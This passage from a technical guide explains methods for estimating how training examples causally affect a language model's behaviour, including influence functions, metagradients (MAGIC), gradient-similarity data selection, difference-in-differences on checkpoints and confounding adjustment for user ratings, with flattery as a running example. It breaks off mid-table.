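D measures the difference between two sets of predictions and is zero when they match. The edit therefore makes the model worse at z while keeping its parameters and other predictions close to their original values.

In causal terms, Y(1) is the score of the finished model, and Y(0) is its score after this edit. A developer who deletes a sentence and retrains gets a different Y(0), because the new model is never trained on the sentence and every later step starts from different parameters. Like the leave-one-out effect, the PBRF tends to give a low score to a sentence with many near-copies, because the edit has to preserve predictions on the copies that remain in the data.

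Bae and colleagues tested how much the difference matters by removing 20 random training examples, one at a time, from several networks. This table gives the correlation between the influence estimates and the change in test loss for networks that classify handwritten digits:

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Trained further from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
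| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The estimates matched the results of retraining well for logistic regression, which satisfies the original assumptions. For a small transformer language model, the largest source of mismatch was stopping training before convergence.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining, and that these estimates are still useful for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. They are less helpful to a developer who plans to delete sentences and retrain. Later papers often still test their estimates against the PBRF. *Groups Don't Move as One* does this for groups of examples, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* does it for single examples. According to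 the latter paper, the method is likely to miss large reorganisations of a model during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still describes the original formula as performing poorly in practice.

### What EK-FAC replaces

Even with G in place of H, the inverse is far too large to calculate directly. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its part of G has a million rows and a million columns, or 10¹² entries. An older algorithm, LiSSA, avoids storing the matrix by approximating the inverse's effect on one gradient at a time, but it often needs thousands of steps, each taking at least as much compute as calculating a gradient.

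K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) simplifies the matrix by ignoring interactions between layers and assuming that a layer's inputs vary independently of the gradients at its outputs. Each layer's part of G factors into two small matrices, G ≈ A ⊗ S. In the example, A is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix that describes how the inputs vary together, and S is a matrix of the same size for the output gradients. Inverting each layer's A and S is enough to invert the whole approximation.

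EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, takes only the main directions of curvature from A and S. It then uses the data to measure the curvature along each of the million directions. This requires storing about three million numbers for the layer instead of 10¹², and the developer needs to calculate them only once per model.

The 2023 study found that EK-FAC approximated the PBRF about as accurately as LiSSA and was much faster. It applied EK-FAC only to the layers that process each token separately and treated the attention layers, which combine information across tokens, as fixed. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that leaving out attention lowered EK-FAC's accuracy score from 0.61 to 0.52 in a test on a small language model. EK-FAC makes influence functions practical to compute,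 but a better approximation of G⁻¹ does not bring the estimand closer to the effect of retraining.

### Influence over many possible training runs

Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer a more favourable interpretation, in which influence functions do approximate retraining if training lasts long enough. Their target is again the whole distribution over training runs. They begin with unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of an example's weight through each training step. Let rₜ be the rate at which the parameters at step t shift as the weight of z falls. With learning rate η and batches of B examples:

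rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)rₜ + (η/B)∇L(z, θₜ)

Hₜ is the curvature of the loss on the current batch, and the last term applies only when that batch contains z. Each appearance of z adds to the shift, and the factor (I − ηHₜ) then shrinks it as training on other examples pulls the parameters back. If η is 0.1, a shift in a direction with curvature 1 shrinks by 10% each step, so about 0.5% of it remains after 50 steps, while a shift in a direction with zero curvature does not shrink.

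Unrolling estimates how sensitive the final parameters are to a training example, whereas the influence function estimates the sensitivity of an optimum that the model may never reach. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) points out that unrolling can therefore account for the learning-rate schedule and for when the example appeared. Unrolling also works for models that have not converged, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) identifies such models as a weakness of influence functions.

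Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that the unrolled shift converges to the influence function plus a component that lies along the flat directions and depends on the history of the run. This holds if the learning rate decays suitably and the model settles into a local minimum, which need not be unique. The proof also assumes that the example's gradient has no component along the flat directions, that the remaining curvature is not arbitrarily close to zero, and that nearby training paths settle quickly enough.

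When these conditions hold, a developer can train several models, shift each one by its own influence estimate, and treat the results as an approximate sample of models trained without z. In a small regression on concrete strength, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. On handwritten digits, influence functions also identified images whose removal would make results vary less between runs, and retraining confirmed this.

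This work suggests another explanation for the poor correlations with retraining. Removing one example barely changes the distribution of trained models, so a single retrained model mostly shows noise. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe leave-one-out estimates as noisy rather than broken, and show that common methods can approximate the leave-one-out distribution. Averaging over more runs reduces noise, but it can't fix a method that estimates the wrong quantity. A language model fine-tuned for three passes is far from the limit in the theorem, so its developer can't rely on the result without testing it.

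### Metagradients and MAGIC

MAGIC doesn't need convergence, because it differentiates the training run that actually took place. Let f(w) be the outcome when example i has training weight wᵢ. The metagradient ∂f/∂wᵢ is the slope of the outcome as that weight changes, allowing for the response of every later step. Ilyas and Engstrom calculate it at the full training set, where every weight is 1, and extend the slope in a straight line:

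f(w) ≈ f(1, …, 1) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂wᵢ)(wᵢ − 1)

Removing an example changes its weight wᵢ from 1 to 0, so the predicted effect of removing a group is minus the sum of the examples' metagradients. If three examples have metagradients of 0.02, 0.01 and −0.005, removing all three should change the outcome by −0.025. Calculating the metagradients once gives a prediction for every possible removal, but only for one outcome.

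*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduced REPLAY, an algorithm for computing metagradients. It starts with the gradient of the outcome at the end of training and works backwards. At each step, it calculates how the outcome depends on the weights of the examples in that batch and on the state of the model before the step. An example's metagradient is the sum of its contributions over all the steps.

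Working backwards requires the model's state at every step, in reverse order, but storing every state would take too much space. REPLAY saves a few states and recreates the others by rerunning short stretches of training with the same random choices. If it divides a run of 1,024 steps into 32 segments, it needs room for roughly 64 states and does about three runs' worth of training steps. In practice, computing one metagradient takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

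Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions by removing random 1% subsets of the training data and retraining. For an image classifier, predicted and actual losses had an average rank correlation of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, an open language model fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97, while EK-FAC and TRAK (which compares compressed gradients) did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also close in absolute size, while those of the other two methods were of the wrong order of magnitude.

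These results are much stronger than those for influence functions, but three features of the test made prediction easier. The retrained models kept the original run's random choices, the researchers measured loss rather than behaviour, and they removed small, random sets of examples. Accuracy fell as they removed more of the data, up to 20%, because a linear approximation is less accurate further from the full training set. Deleting all the highest-scoring examples could change the model more than deleting the same number at random.

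The straight-line approximation also requires the trained model to respond smoothly to small changes in the examples' weights. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training routines often lacked this smoothness and produced infinite or useless metagradients. Their test for smoothness trains one model at the original setting, a second after a small change to that setting, and a third after the same change is made again. If both changes move the model's parameters in the same direction, the routine is smooth. Widening the image classifier's network, moving its normalisation layers and scaling down its final output all made training smoother but slightly reduced its accuracy. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of training beforehand were enough to make a routine smooth, although the method cannot then score the data used in those steps. Fine-tuning may already be smooth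 for the same reason, since it starts from a pretrained model.

For a company with 50,000 examples and a one-hour fine-tuning run, computing one metagradient would take three to five hours and score every example. The outcome must be a single number, such as the average log-probability of flattering replies to 1,000 prompts. The scores would describe only that run, and averaging them over ten runs with different random choices would take 30 to 50 hours.

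### Many outcomes at once

MAGIC needs a separate replay of training for each prompt, so a developer who wants a separate set of scores for each of 500 prompts needs 500 replays. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs fewer. The effects of n examples on k outcomes form a table with k rows and n columns. One replay can measure any weighted mixture of the rows, so the method measures a few well-chosen mixtures and estimates each row from them. Each replay also needs an extra forward pass through training to measure how much each row has in common with the mixture.

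Their method for predicting removals, SPELL, chooses each new mixture to cover outcomes that the earlier ones captured poorly. They tested it on 500 outcomes with an image classifier and with a language model fine-tuned on short stories. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual results after removing a random 1% of the data:

| Replays | Image classifier | Language model |
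|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

Using a tenth of the replays therefore keeps only about two-fifths of the accuracy. SPELL still did better than random mixtures, which scored 0.25 and 0.32 with 50 replays, and better than using the replays on 50 of the outcomes. A developer who only needs to know about average flattery should calculate that one metagradient exactly. Chen and colleagues' method is the better choice when different prompts may have different causes.

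### Gradient similarity

A simpler approach ignores the curvature and most of the training run. It keeps only the first term of the one-step formula in the previous section, which is −η times the dot product of the training example's gradient and a target text's gradient.

The influence function also reduces to this when the damping is very heavy, since G + λI is then almost equal to λI. According to *Steering by Influence* (2026), including the curvature favours examples that affect a specific concept over those that disturb the model broadly.

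LESS (Xia et al., 2024) applies this idea to instruction data. It trains a model briefly, compresses each example's gradient, and picks the examples whose gradients best match those of a few examples of the target task. Engstrom and colleagues compared LESS with repeated metagradient steps on Gemma-2B. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy was 41.2% with all the data, 41.8% with LESS, and 42.5% with metagradients. On a set of reasoning tasks, LESS matched the 35.2% baseline, while metagradients reached 36.7%. The metagradient method showed signs of overfitting, because it adjusted the counts of about 270,000 examples to suit only a handful of target samples.

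The dot product favours short sequences. An example's gradient is usually the average over its tokens, and the gradients of different tokens partly cancel, so longer responses tend to have smaller gradients. If the token gradients pointed in unrelated directions, the gradient of a 10-token reply would be about three times as large as that of a 100-token reply. A filter based on dot products could therefore select short replies regardless of their content. LESS instead uses cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the magnitudes of both gradients and so compares only their directions.

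In *LearnAlign*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) object that cosine similarity also discards useful information about how strongly an example affects the model. They select problems for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and training makes its correct answers more likely. Instead of using gradient length, they weight each problem by p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate. The weight is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds nine times in ten, and 0 when it always succeeds or always fails.

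A model trained on 1,000 problems chosen this way averaged 42.4% on five benchmarks, compared with 44.9% for one trained on all 17,000. However, Li and colleagues favour problems whose gradients match those of the rest of the training set, rather than those of a separate target. If most of the training set encouraged flattery, this rule would tend to keep the flattering examples. The success rate also has no obvious equivalent for conversations without a correct answer.

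In *GradAlign*, Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) use a small set of trusted validation problems as a separate target. They rank each candidate by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the average gradient on that set, and they recalculate everything each round because the model's own answers change as it learns. They estimate that this adds about 65% overhead to training. They also prove that, under simplifying conditions, the gradient they calculate is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of expected accuracy. The method therefore targets how often the model's own answers are right, rather than its loss on a reference text. A developer could try the same approach with flattery by having a judge mark each sampled reply as flattering or not.

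These similarity scores don't measure effects in the units of the outcome. An example with a cosine of 0.2 could raise flattery by 0.001 points or by 1 point. Multiplying a dot product by the learning rate gives a change in loss, but only for one step from one checkpoint, and it doesn't account for how later training strengthens or reverses that change. Adding up the cosines of 500 examples doesn't predict the result of deleting them either. A developer can still use the scores to rank examples and decide which groups to test by retraining.

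### A failure on matched sentences

MAGIC's accuracy on random removals doesn't guarantee useful scores for individual sentences. In 2026, researchers used it to study how writing style in training text affects a model's attitude to animal welfare. They wrote pairs of passages of about 140 characters. The passages in each pair shared a topic but differed in one feature, such as whether they hedged or asserted a claim. As they expanded the data from 100 to 1,000 pairs, the estimated effects shrank towards zero, and the estimates for the passages with the largest apparent effects changed sign from one version of the data to the next.

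They attribute this to matched passages having nearly identical gradients, so that the small differences that remain mostly reflect noise from the order of training. Some shrinkage would occur even with a perfect method, because each passage's share of the total weight falls tenfold when the data grows tenfold, so the changes of sign are more worrying. Predictions for held-out subsets were also unstable across random seeds, and some calculations failed numerically. Effects differ between runs, but MAGIC also sometimes failed to predict the run it was applied to.

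The method had worked in an earlier experiment on the same subject. Researchers fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on 118 sections about animal welfare that volunteers had added to Wikipedia, and on 118 Wikipedia passages about other topics. In each of five runs with different training orders, the ten highest-scoring documents for questions about animal welfare were all animal-welfare sections. For other questions about the same companies and people, these sections made up about half of the top ten, the share expected by chance. But whole topics differ far more than two wordings of one sentence, and a keyword search might also have separated these documents. The rankings of individual documents also varied between runs.

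After abandoning scores for individual passages, the researchers took each feature and fine-tuned separate models on 100 passages with it and on their 100 counterparts without it. Both of the models they tested were less inclined towards the pro-welfare answer after training on hedged passages than after training on assertive ones. The effect of style was therefore measurable across 100 passages together, even though MAGIC had given no stable estimate for single passages.

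### Testing scores on held-out subsets

Before deleting anything, a developer can test whether the scores predict the results of retraining. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score, which Ilyas and Engstrom calculate as follows:

1. Draw random subsets that each leave out the same share of the training data, such as 1% or 5%.
2. Predict the outcome for each subset by adding up the scores of the examples it leaves out.
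3. Train a model on each subset and measure the actual outcome.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outcomes.

Using these subsets to choose the damping or any other setting will make the test result look better than it should. More subsets make the test more precise. With 50, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.26 to 0.68, which rules out guessing but is too wide to separate two similar methods. Chen and colleagues retrained 300 models for each comparison.

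If the aim is to predict average effects, noise limits the correlation that even perfect scores can reach. When the variance between repeated runs is r times the variance between subsets, the limit is 1/√(1 + r). The ratios that Vary and colleagues measured imply a limit of about 0.85 for GPT-2 and 0.48 for their image classifier, so a correlation of 0.4 could be poor for GPT-2 but close to the limit for the classifier. Averaging five runs per subset would raise the classifier's limit to about 0.77.

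Correlation also doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. Plotting actual changes against predicted ones gives a slope, which should be close to 1 if the scores are in the right units. If the slope is 0.5, the method predicts twice the real effect, and the developer can halve the scores. The developer can also use the same plot to convert similarity scores into points of flattery, if the relationship is roughly linear.

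A good result on random subsets is stronger evidence for the scores of influential examples than for those of typical ones. Chen and colleagues show that, if effects add up, the correlation across random subsets equals the correlation between the estimated and true effects of individual examples. A few examples with large effects can dominate that correlation, so scores near zero may have the wrong sign even when it is high. The test also doesn't directly measure the effect of any single example, since leaving out 1% of 50,000 examples removes 500 at once.

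The developer should therefore also train models on some subsets that resemble the planned filter's output, such as one without the 500 highest-scoring examples, and compare their behaviour scores with those of models trained after removing the same number of random examples. Other methods can then be tested against these models without further training. If a language-model judge's ratings predict the models' behaviour as well as the gradients do, the developer can use the judge instead.

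## Estimating effects from training runs that were not randomised for the purpose

Training on random subsets and computing metagradients both take a lot of new computation. Many developers already have records that might need less computation to use, such as checkpoints from one run, test scores from earlier runs on other data mixtures, or a model's ratings of candidate examples. None of these comes from an experiment designed to measure the effect of a sentence. A developer who uses them must argue that the treated and untreated units were comparable anyway, or adjust for their differences.

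### Comparing text before and after a model trains on it

Partway through a training run, a model has trained on some passages and not yet on others. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* uses this difference to estimate memorisation, which it defines as the causal effect that training on a passage has on the model's ability to predict that passage.

The simplest estimate takes the average log-probability of passages the model has trained on and subtracts the average for held-out passages. This is unbiased if both groups are random samples of the same text. But if the held-out passages are harder to predict, the estimate includes that difference too. Difference-in-differences, a method from economics, avoids this by comparing how much each group improves. Let A(t) be the average log-probability at checkpoint t of the passages used at training step g, and let H(t) be the average for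 the held-out passages. The estimated effect is:

τ̂(g, t) = [A(t) − A(g − 1)] − [H(t) − H(g − 1)]

Suppose the trained passages go from −2.60 per token just before step g to −2.50 afterwards, while the held-out ones go from −2.70 to −2.63. The estimated effect is 0.10 − 0.07 = 0.03. Subtracting the final averages would give 0.13, mostly because the trained passages were easier from the start.

The estimator assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have improved equally if the model had not trained on either. If A⁰(t) is the average that the trained passages would have had without that training, then:

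E[A⁰(t) − A⁰(g − 1)] = E[H(t) − H(g − 1)]

It also assumes that training on a passage has no effect before it happens, which is true by design during a first pass through the data.

Shuffling the data makes parallel trends plausible. Pythia's developers shuffled the text before dividing it into batches, so the passages the model read at step 40,000 differ only by chance from those it read at step 60,000. The held-out passages are less certain to resemble the training passages, because the developers removed near-duplicates from the training text but may not have removed them from the validation text. Difference-in-differences allows for a constant gap between the groups, but not for a gap that would have changed even without training on either group. A developer can look for such a change at checkpoints before step g, when the model has trained on neither group.

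The method also reduces noise, because a passage that is hard to predict before training usually remains hard to predict afterwards. If log-probabilities at the two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.95 across passages, the estimate has a tenth of the variance of the simple difference.

The researchers studied six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. Pythia's evenly spaced checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so they treated the roughly one million passages used in training between two consecutive checkpoints as a single group. At every checkpoint, they scored 100 passages from each group and 2,000 held-out passages.

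Larger models memorised more, and the smallest model showed no lasting memorisation. The effect of training on a group, measured at the first checkpoint afterwards, rose and fell with the learning rate. This effect faded as training continued, levelling off after about 25,000 steps. At the end of the first pass, the most recent passages had the largest effects, while many earlier groups had no detectable effect. The researchers therefore suggest placing text early in training if a model should learn from it but not memorise it.

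Effects in small models only sometimes predicted effects in large ones well. Across all groups and checkpoints, the effects in the 12-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.80 with those in the 410-million-parameter model, but only 0.24 with those in the 70-million-parameter model.

These are average effects over groups of passages, and they concern memorisation rather than behaviour. If training on a group of passages makes the model better at predicting all text, it also gets better at predicting the held-out passages, and the estimator subtracts that shared improvement. The estimator would also subtract a change in how the model treats users, because that effect would be shared too. Flattery also has only one score per checkpoint, so there is no held-out group to compare it with.

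A developer could instead measure flattery at each checkpoint and see whether it rises more after stretches of training with many apologetic replies. Shuffling the data makes this comparison fair, but it also makes the stretches too similar for it to detect much. Suppose 2,000 of a company's 50,000 examples are apologetic replies, and each raises flattery by 0.01 points. With 128 examples per batch, a stretch of 50 steps contains 6,400 examples, of which about 256 are apologetic, give or take 15. An extra 15 would raise flattery by 0.15 points, but measuring flattery on 1,000 prompts adds noise of about 1.5 points. Sorting the data by topic would create larger contrasts, but it would also confound topic with the stage of training.

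A developer who accepts a cruder approximation can use checkpoints to estimate the effects of single examples. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) estimates each example's contribution to training from sparse checkpoints, because an exact calculation needs the parameters at every step. The researchers calculated both the estimate and the exact value for 100 examples per step in three stretches of training. The two correlated positively in all three, and much more strongly later in training, when the parameters change less between checkpoints. But the measure isn't tied to a particular task, so a high value doesn't show that an example made the model flatter users.

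### Comparing facts within one finished model

*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* was an early attempt to estimate effects without retraining, using only finished models and their training text. It examined whether models fill in a blank with the name that appears most often near the subject, regardless of the question.

The researchers drew a causal graph, a diagram of which variables they believed affect which others. They used it to find the confounders Z and then applied a standard adjustment:

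P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z)

Here do(X) means setting X by intervention rather than observing it. The formula compares treated and untreated cases within each level of Z, then averages over the levels. The researchers also matched each treated case with a similar untreated one.

For example, "Safari" appears in the same sentence as "Apple" 269 times and "Google" 256 times, so Apple is the treated case and Google its match. Because Apple makes Safari, a model that answers "Apple" may simply know that fact. The researchers therefore included questions with a different meaning, such as which company Safari "was sold to".

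They estimated the effect of a name being the one that appeared most often with the subject. In BERT-base, an early language model, this raised the probability of predicting the name by 18.5 percentage points. In their own version of RoBERTa, a similar model, the increase was only 5.8 points. Being the name that appeared most often with the wording of the question had a larger effect in that model, 16.6 points.

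As a control, they repeated the analysis on untrained models with random parameters, which the training data cannot have affected. Most estimates were close to zero, but those for the wording of the question ranged from −3.5 to 3.6 points. The estimate of 3.1 points for one trained model, ALBERT-base, is therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

The main weakness is that the graph could be missing a confounder, and the researchers leave for later work the question of how much a missing confounder could change the results. Their treatment is also a statistic of the whole corpus, so a developer who wanted to change which name most often appears with "Safari" would have to edit several sentences, and the estimates don't show which ones matter.

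### Learning from many runs with different mixtures

A company that has fine-tuned many models can compare training runs instead of passages. But engineers usually choose a mixture with the available data in mind, which can bias the comparison. For example, if they add more safety examples whenever the other data is poor, models trained on more safety data will tend to score worse, even if the safety examples helped.

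Tang and colleagues' method is designed to adjust for this. For each run, let T be the shares of the data from each source, X the recorded features of the data pool, and Y the trained model's average test score. They use the logarithm of the shares, Z = log(T + ε), where ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite when a share is zero. Going from 5% to 10% then counts as much as going from 20% to 40%, which allows for diminishing returns. Within the range of mixtures tried, they assume that:

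E[Y(T) | X] ≈ g(X) + θ(X) · Z

Here g(X) is a baseline score for a pool with features X, and θ(X) contains one effect for each source, which can differ between pools. They estimate θ by double machine learning, using what the pool's features leave unexplained in the score and the shares:

Ỹ = Y − E[Y | X]

Z̃ = Z − E[Z | X]

θ̂ minimises Σᵢ (Ỹᵢ − θ(Xᵢ) · Z̃ᵢ)²

In the example above, Z̃ is the part of the safety share that pool quality doesn't explain. The predictions for each run come from models fitted to other runs, so they can't fit that run's noise. A causal forest, which averages many decision trees, then estimates how the effects vary with the features.

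A simple formula gives each source a share of the mixture in proportion to its effect, or no share if the effect is negative. For example, effects of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and −0.2 would give shares of 60%, 30%, 10%, 0% and 0%. A second version uses the fitted model to score 100,000 random mixtures and averages the best 100.

The estimates are causal only if, among pools with the same features, the choice of mixture was unrelated to anything else that affects the score. This condition may fail if engineers chose each mixture after seeing how the previous model performed, and Tang and colleagues say that the causal interpretation should then be weakened. The estimates also require positivity, so if no run used more than 20% safety data, we can't use the records to estimate the effect of using 40%.

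Tang and colleagues drew their own 512 mixtures at random, so their results don't show whether the adjustment works on confounded records. The experiment does show how well effects estimated on a 0.5-billion-parameter model carry over to one with 7 billion. They compared their mixtures with several alternatives:

- RegMix predicts validation loss from the mixture and picks the mixture with the best prediction.
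- DoReMi trains a small model to find shares that protect against poor performance on any one source.
- ODM adjusts the shares during training.
- DMO chooses shares to minimise validation loss, using a model of how loss falls as data grows.

| How the 7B model's mixture was chosen | Kinds of test used for the estimates | Held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 60.0 | 49.6 |
| Best of the 512 small runs | 59.5 | 46.4 |
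| RegMix | 60.1 | 48.1 |
| DoReMi | 59.5 | 46.2 |
| ODM | 58.0 | 48.0 |
| DMO | 60.4 | 49.0 |
| Causal model, formula | 61.8 | 49.1 |
| Causal model, search | 62.3 | 48.0 |

The search version beat RegMix by 2.1 points on the first set of tests. A version that predicted test scores but ignored the pool's features reached 61.3. About half of the gain over RegMix, which predicts loss, may therefore come from predicting test scores instead, and the rest from letting effects vary between pools.

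The search version improved only two of six abilities compared with equal shares. Coding rose from 53.6 to 64.4, and safety, measured by a test of choosing truthful answers, rose from 53.5 to 61.0. Knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following all fell slightly. A developer who cares about one behaviour should therefore fit the model to that behaviour rather than to an average.

These differences may be partly noise, because all the experiments used the same random seed. When Tang and colleagues trained the small model on 400,000 examples, the formula's mixture scored 33.4 and the search's mixture scored 30.7. Both mixtures were derived from the same estimates, but the gap between them was larger than the search version's lead over RegMix in the table. The estimates also depended on the prediction method. The chosen combination reached 0.17 on a measure of how well the estimated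 effects explain the remaining variation in scores, but using a random forest to predict the scores lowered this to −0.06.

The effects transferred to another pool. Tang and colleagues refitted the model to coding and mathematics scores from the original runs, then used it to choose a mixture of long reasoning examples for a different 4-billion-parameter language model. The language model averaged 66.7 with this mixture, compared with 63.8 for equal shares and 64.7 for the best alternative.

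Reusing runs in this way could save a lot of computation. The compute for a training run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples, so the 512 small runs took about 4.6 times as much compute as training the 7B model once. A company that already had suitable records would not need to do those runs.

The method can only help a developer choose between sources, because the treatment is each source's share of the training data. Two mathematics examples get the same estimate even if one is helpful and the other harmful. The developer could divide the data more finely, for example by treating apologetic replies as a separate source, but 512 runs can support estimates for perhaps dozens of such groups, not for 50,000 individual examples.

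### Removing a known bias from a selection score

Scores for individual examples are easy to obtain, but they may partly measure something irrelevant. One popular score for reasoning data is the average log-probability the model assigns to the tokens of a response before training on it. The idea is that a model learns best from responses to which it already assigns high probability.

Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, show that this score favours responses with long reasoning steps. The first token of a step is usually hard to predict because the reasoning could go in many directions. A longer step has more easily predicted tokens after the first, and these raise the average. In their examples, an 8-token step that begins with "But again" averages −2.15, while a 67-token step that begins the same way averages −0.41.

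They correct the score with a regression. For each response, s is the average log-probability of all tokens, s_first is the average for the first tokens of steps, and s_rest is the average for the others. Z is the number of steps divided by the number of tokens, so it is small when steps are long:

s = β₁ s_first + β₂ s_rest + γZ + error

corrected score = s − γZ

Across all the data, the estimate of γ was −0.68. The correction therefore raises the score of a response with 10 tokens per step (Z = 0.10) by 0.068, and that of a response with 50 tokens per step (Z = 0.02) by 0.014. A simpler correction ignores first tokens and uses s_rest alone.

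To test the corrections, Wang and colleagues had four models write five responses each to 800 mathematics problems. They kept five of the 20 responses to each problem and trained four other models on each selection. This table gives the average results on four mathematics benchmarks, where "local" log-probability is a variant that scores each step using only the question and the few steps before it:

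| Model trained | Log-probability | Local log-probability | First tokens ignored | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 31.4 | 36.5 | 44.6 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 42.4 | 44.1 | 52.9 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.8 | 65.8 | 72.8 | 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.8 | 30.6 | 40.6 | 45.4 |

They report that, on average across this dataset and a second one, ignoring first tokens improves on the local score by 6.28 points and the regression improves on it by 9.08 points.

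The regression that Wang and colleagues describe as causal debiasing corrects a predictor. It does not estimate a treatment effect, because no trained model's performance appears in the equation. The equation also approximates an arithmetic identity, since the overall average always equals Z × s_first + (1 − Z) × s_rest. The fitted values of β₁ and β₂, 0.066 and 0.944, are about what this identity would give for responses with 15 tokens per step. The causal evidence comes from the retraining, which measures the effect of switching from one selection rule to another.

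A further test suggests that the corrected score is not the main reason for the improvement. Wang and colleagues trained models on the responses with the lowest corrected scores. Averaged over the four models and four benchmarks, these models reached 50.6, compared with 54.1 for the highest corrected scores and 43.1 for the highest local log-probabilities. Training on the responses with the lowest corrected scores therefore still produced about two-thirds of the gain.

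Most of the benefit may come from no longer concentrating on responses with long steps. Wang and colleagues observe that the uncorrected methods tend to take too many responses from a single source model, while theirs draw more evenly on all four. Choosing responses at random would also spread them across the models, but their main comparison doesn't include random selection, so it's unclear how much the corrected score adds.

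A developer could use the same kind of correction on a language-model judge that rates long replies as more flattering. They would regress the ratings on length and subtract length's contribution, so that the filter no longer removes replies merely for being long. But if training on long replies makes a model flatter users more, the correction would remove useful information. The regression can't distinguish these cases, because it uses only the judge's ratings and the replies' lengths. The developer would have to retrain on the data selected with and without the correction, and measure how much each resulting model flatters users.

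### What each design needs

| Design | Finest unit | Key assumption | Check available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences on checkpoints | All passages read between two checkpoints, or one type of passage among them | Without training on them, the trained passages would have improved as much as the held-out ones | Compare the two groups' trends before the model trained on either |
| Modelling scores from many runs | A source or other large category of data | Among pools with the same recorded features, the choice of mixture was unrelated to other causes of the score | Train on the recommended mixture and on equal shares, with several seeds each |
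| Adjusting a selection score | A single response | The feature removed from the score doesn't itself change what the model learns | Retrain on responses with high corrected scores, high uncorrected scores and random responses |

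## Using readers' responses as the outcome

A company that runs a chatbot usually has records of how users responded to its replies, such as ratings, complaints and cancelled subscriptions. These records give evidence about the other causal effect of a text, its effect on the person who reads it. Replies with good outcomes are natural candidates for training data, and the company can find them without extra training runs.

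But a logged outcome also reflects the topic, the reader and the writer. For example, experts might ask harder questions and rate answers more strictly. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) lists such user-specific confounding as a persistent problem in learning from preferences. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues) shows that direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, inherits bias from topic, style and users' objectives.

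### A false gain of 18 points

Suppose a company has 200 rated replies, half about resetting passwords and half about disputed charges. Passwords are the easy topic, where satisfaction averages 70. Disputed charges are the hard one, where it averages 40. Warmth makes no difference to satisfaction on either topic, but most of the warm replies are about passwords:

| Topic | Warm replies | Plain replies | Average satisfaction |
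|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | 80 | 20 | 70 |
| Disputed charges | 20 | 80 | 40 |

Warm replies average (80 × 70 + 20 × 40)/100 = 64 because 80% of them are about passwords, and plain ones average (20 × 70 + 80 × 40)/100 = 46 because 80% of them are about disputed charges. Warmth therefore seems to add 18 points, even though warm and plain replies on the same topic have the same average rating. If ratings vary little within each topic, a filter that keeps replies rated above 60 will keep the password replies, 80% of which are warm, and delete nearly all the replies about disputed charges.

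Inverse-propensity weighting corrects the comparison. The probability that a reply is warm is 0.8 for passwords and 0.2 for disputed charges. Each warm reply about a password gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, so the 80 such replies count as 100. Each warm reply about a disputed charge gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so the 20 such replies also count as 100. The weighted average for warm replies is (100 × 70 + 100 × 40)/200 = 55. The same calculation for plain replies gives 55, so the estimated effect of warmth is zero.

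Another approach is to predict satisfaction from topic and warmth, then compare the predictions for warm and plain replies. A doubly robust estimator combines this with weighting. In the form that Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, set out, the estimated average satisfaction if every reply were warm is:

μ̂₁ = (1/n) Σᵢ [Q̂₁(xᵢ) + tᵢ(yᵢ − Q̂₁(xᵢ))/ê(xᵢ)]

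Here xᵢ is the topic, tᵢ is 1 for a warm reply and 0 for a plain one, and yᵢ is satisfaction. Q̂₁ is the predicted satisfaction with a warm reply, and ê is the estimated propensity. The second term corrects the prediction using its errors on the warm replies. A similar formula gives the average satisfaction if every reply were plain.

This table shows what happens in the example when the outcome model, the propensities, or both are wrong. The wrong outcome model ignores topic and predicts 64 for any warm reply and 46 for any plain one. The wrong propensities are 0.5 for both topics.

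| Outcome model | Propensities | All warm | All plain | Estimated effect |
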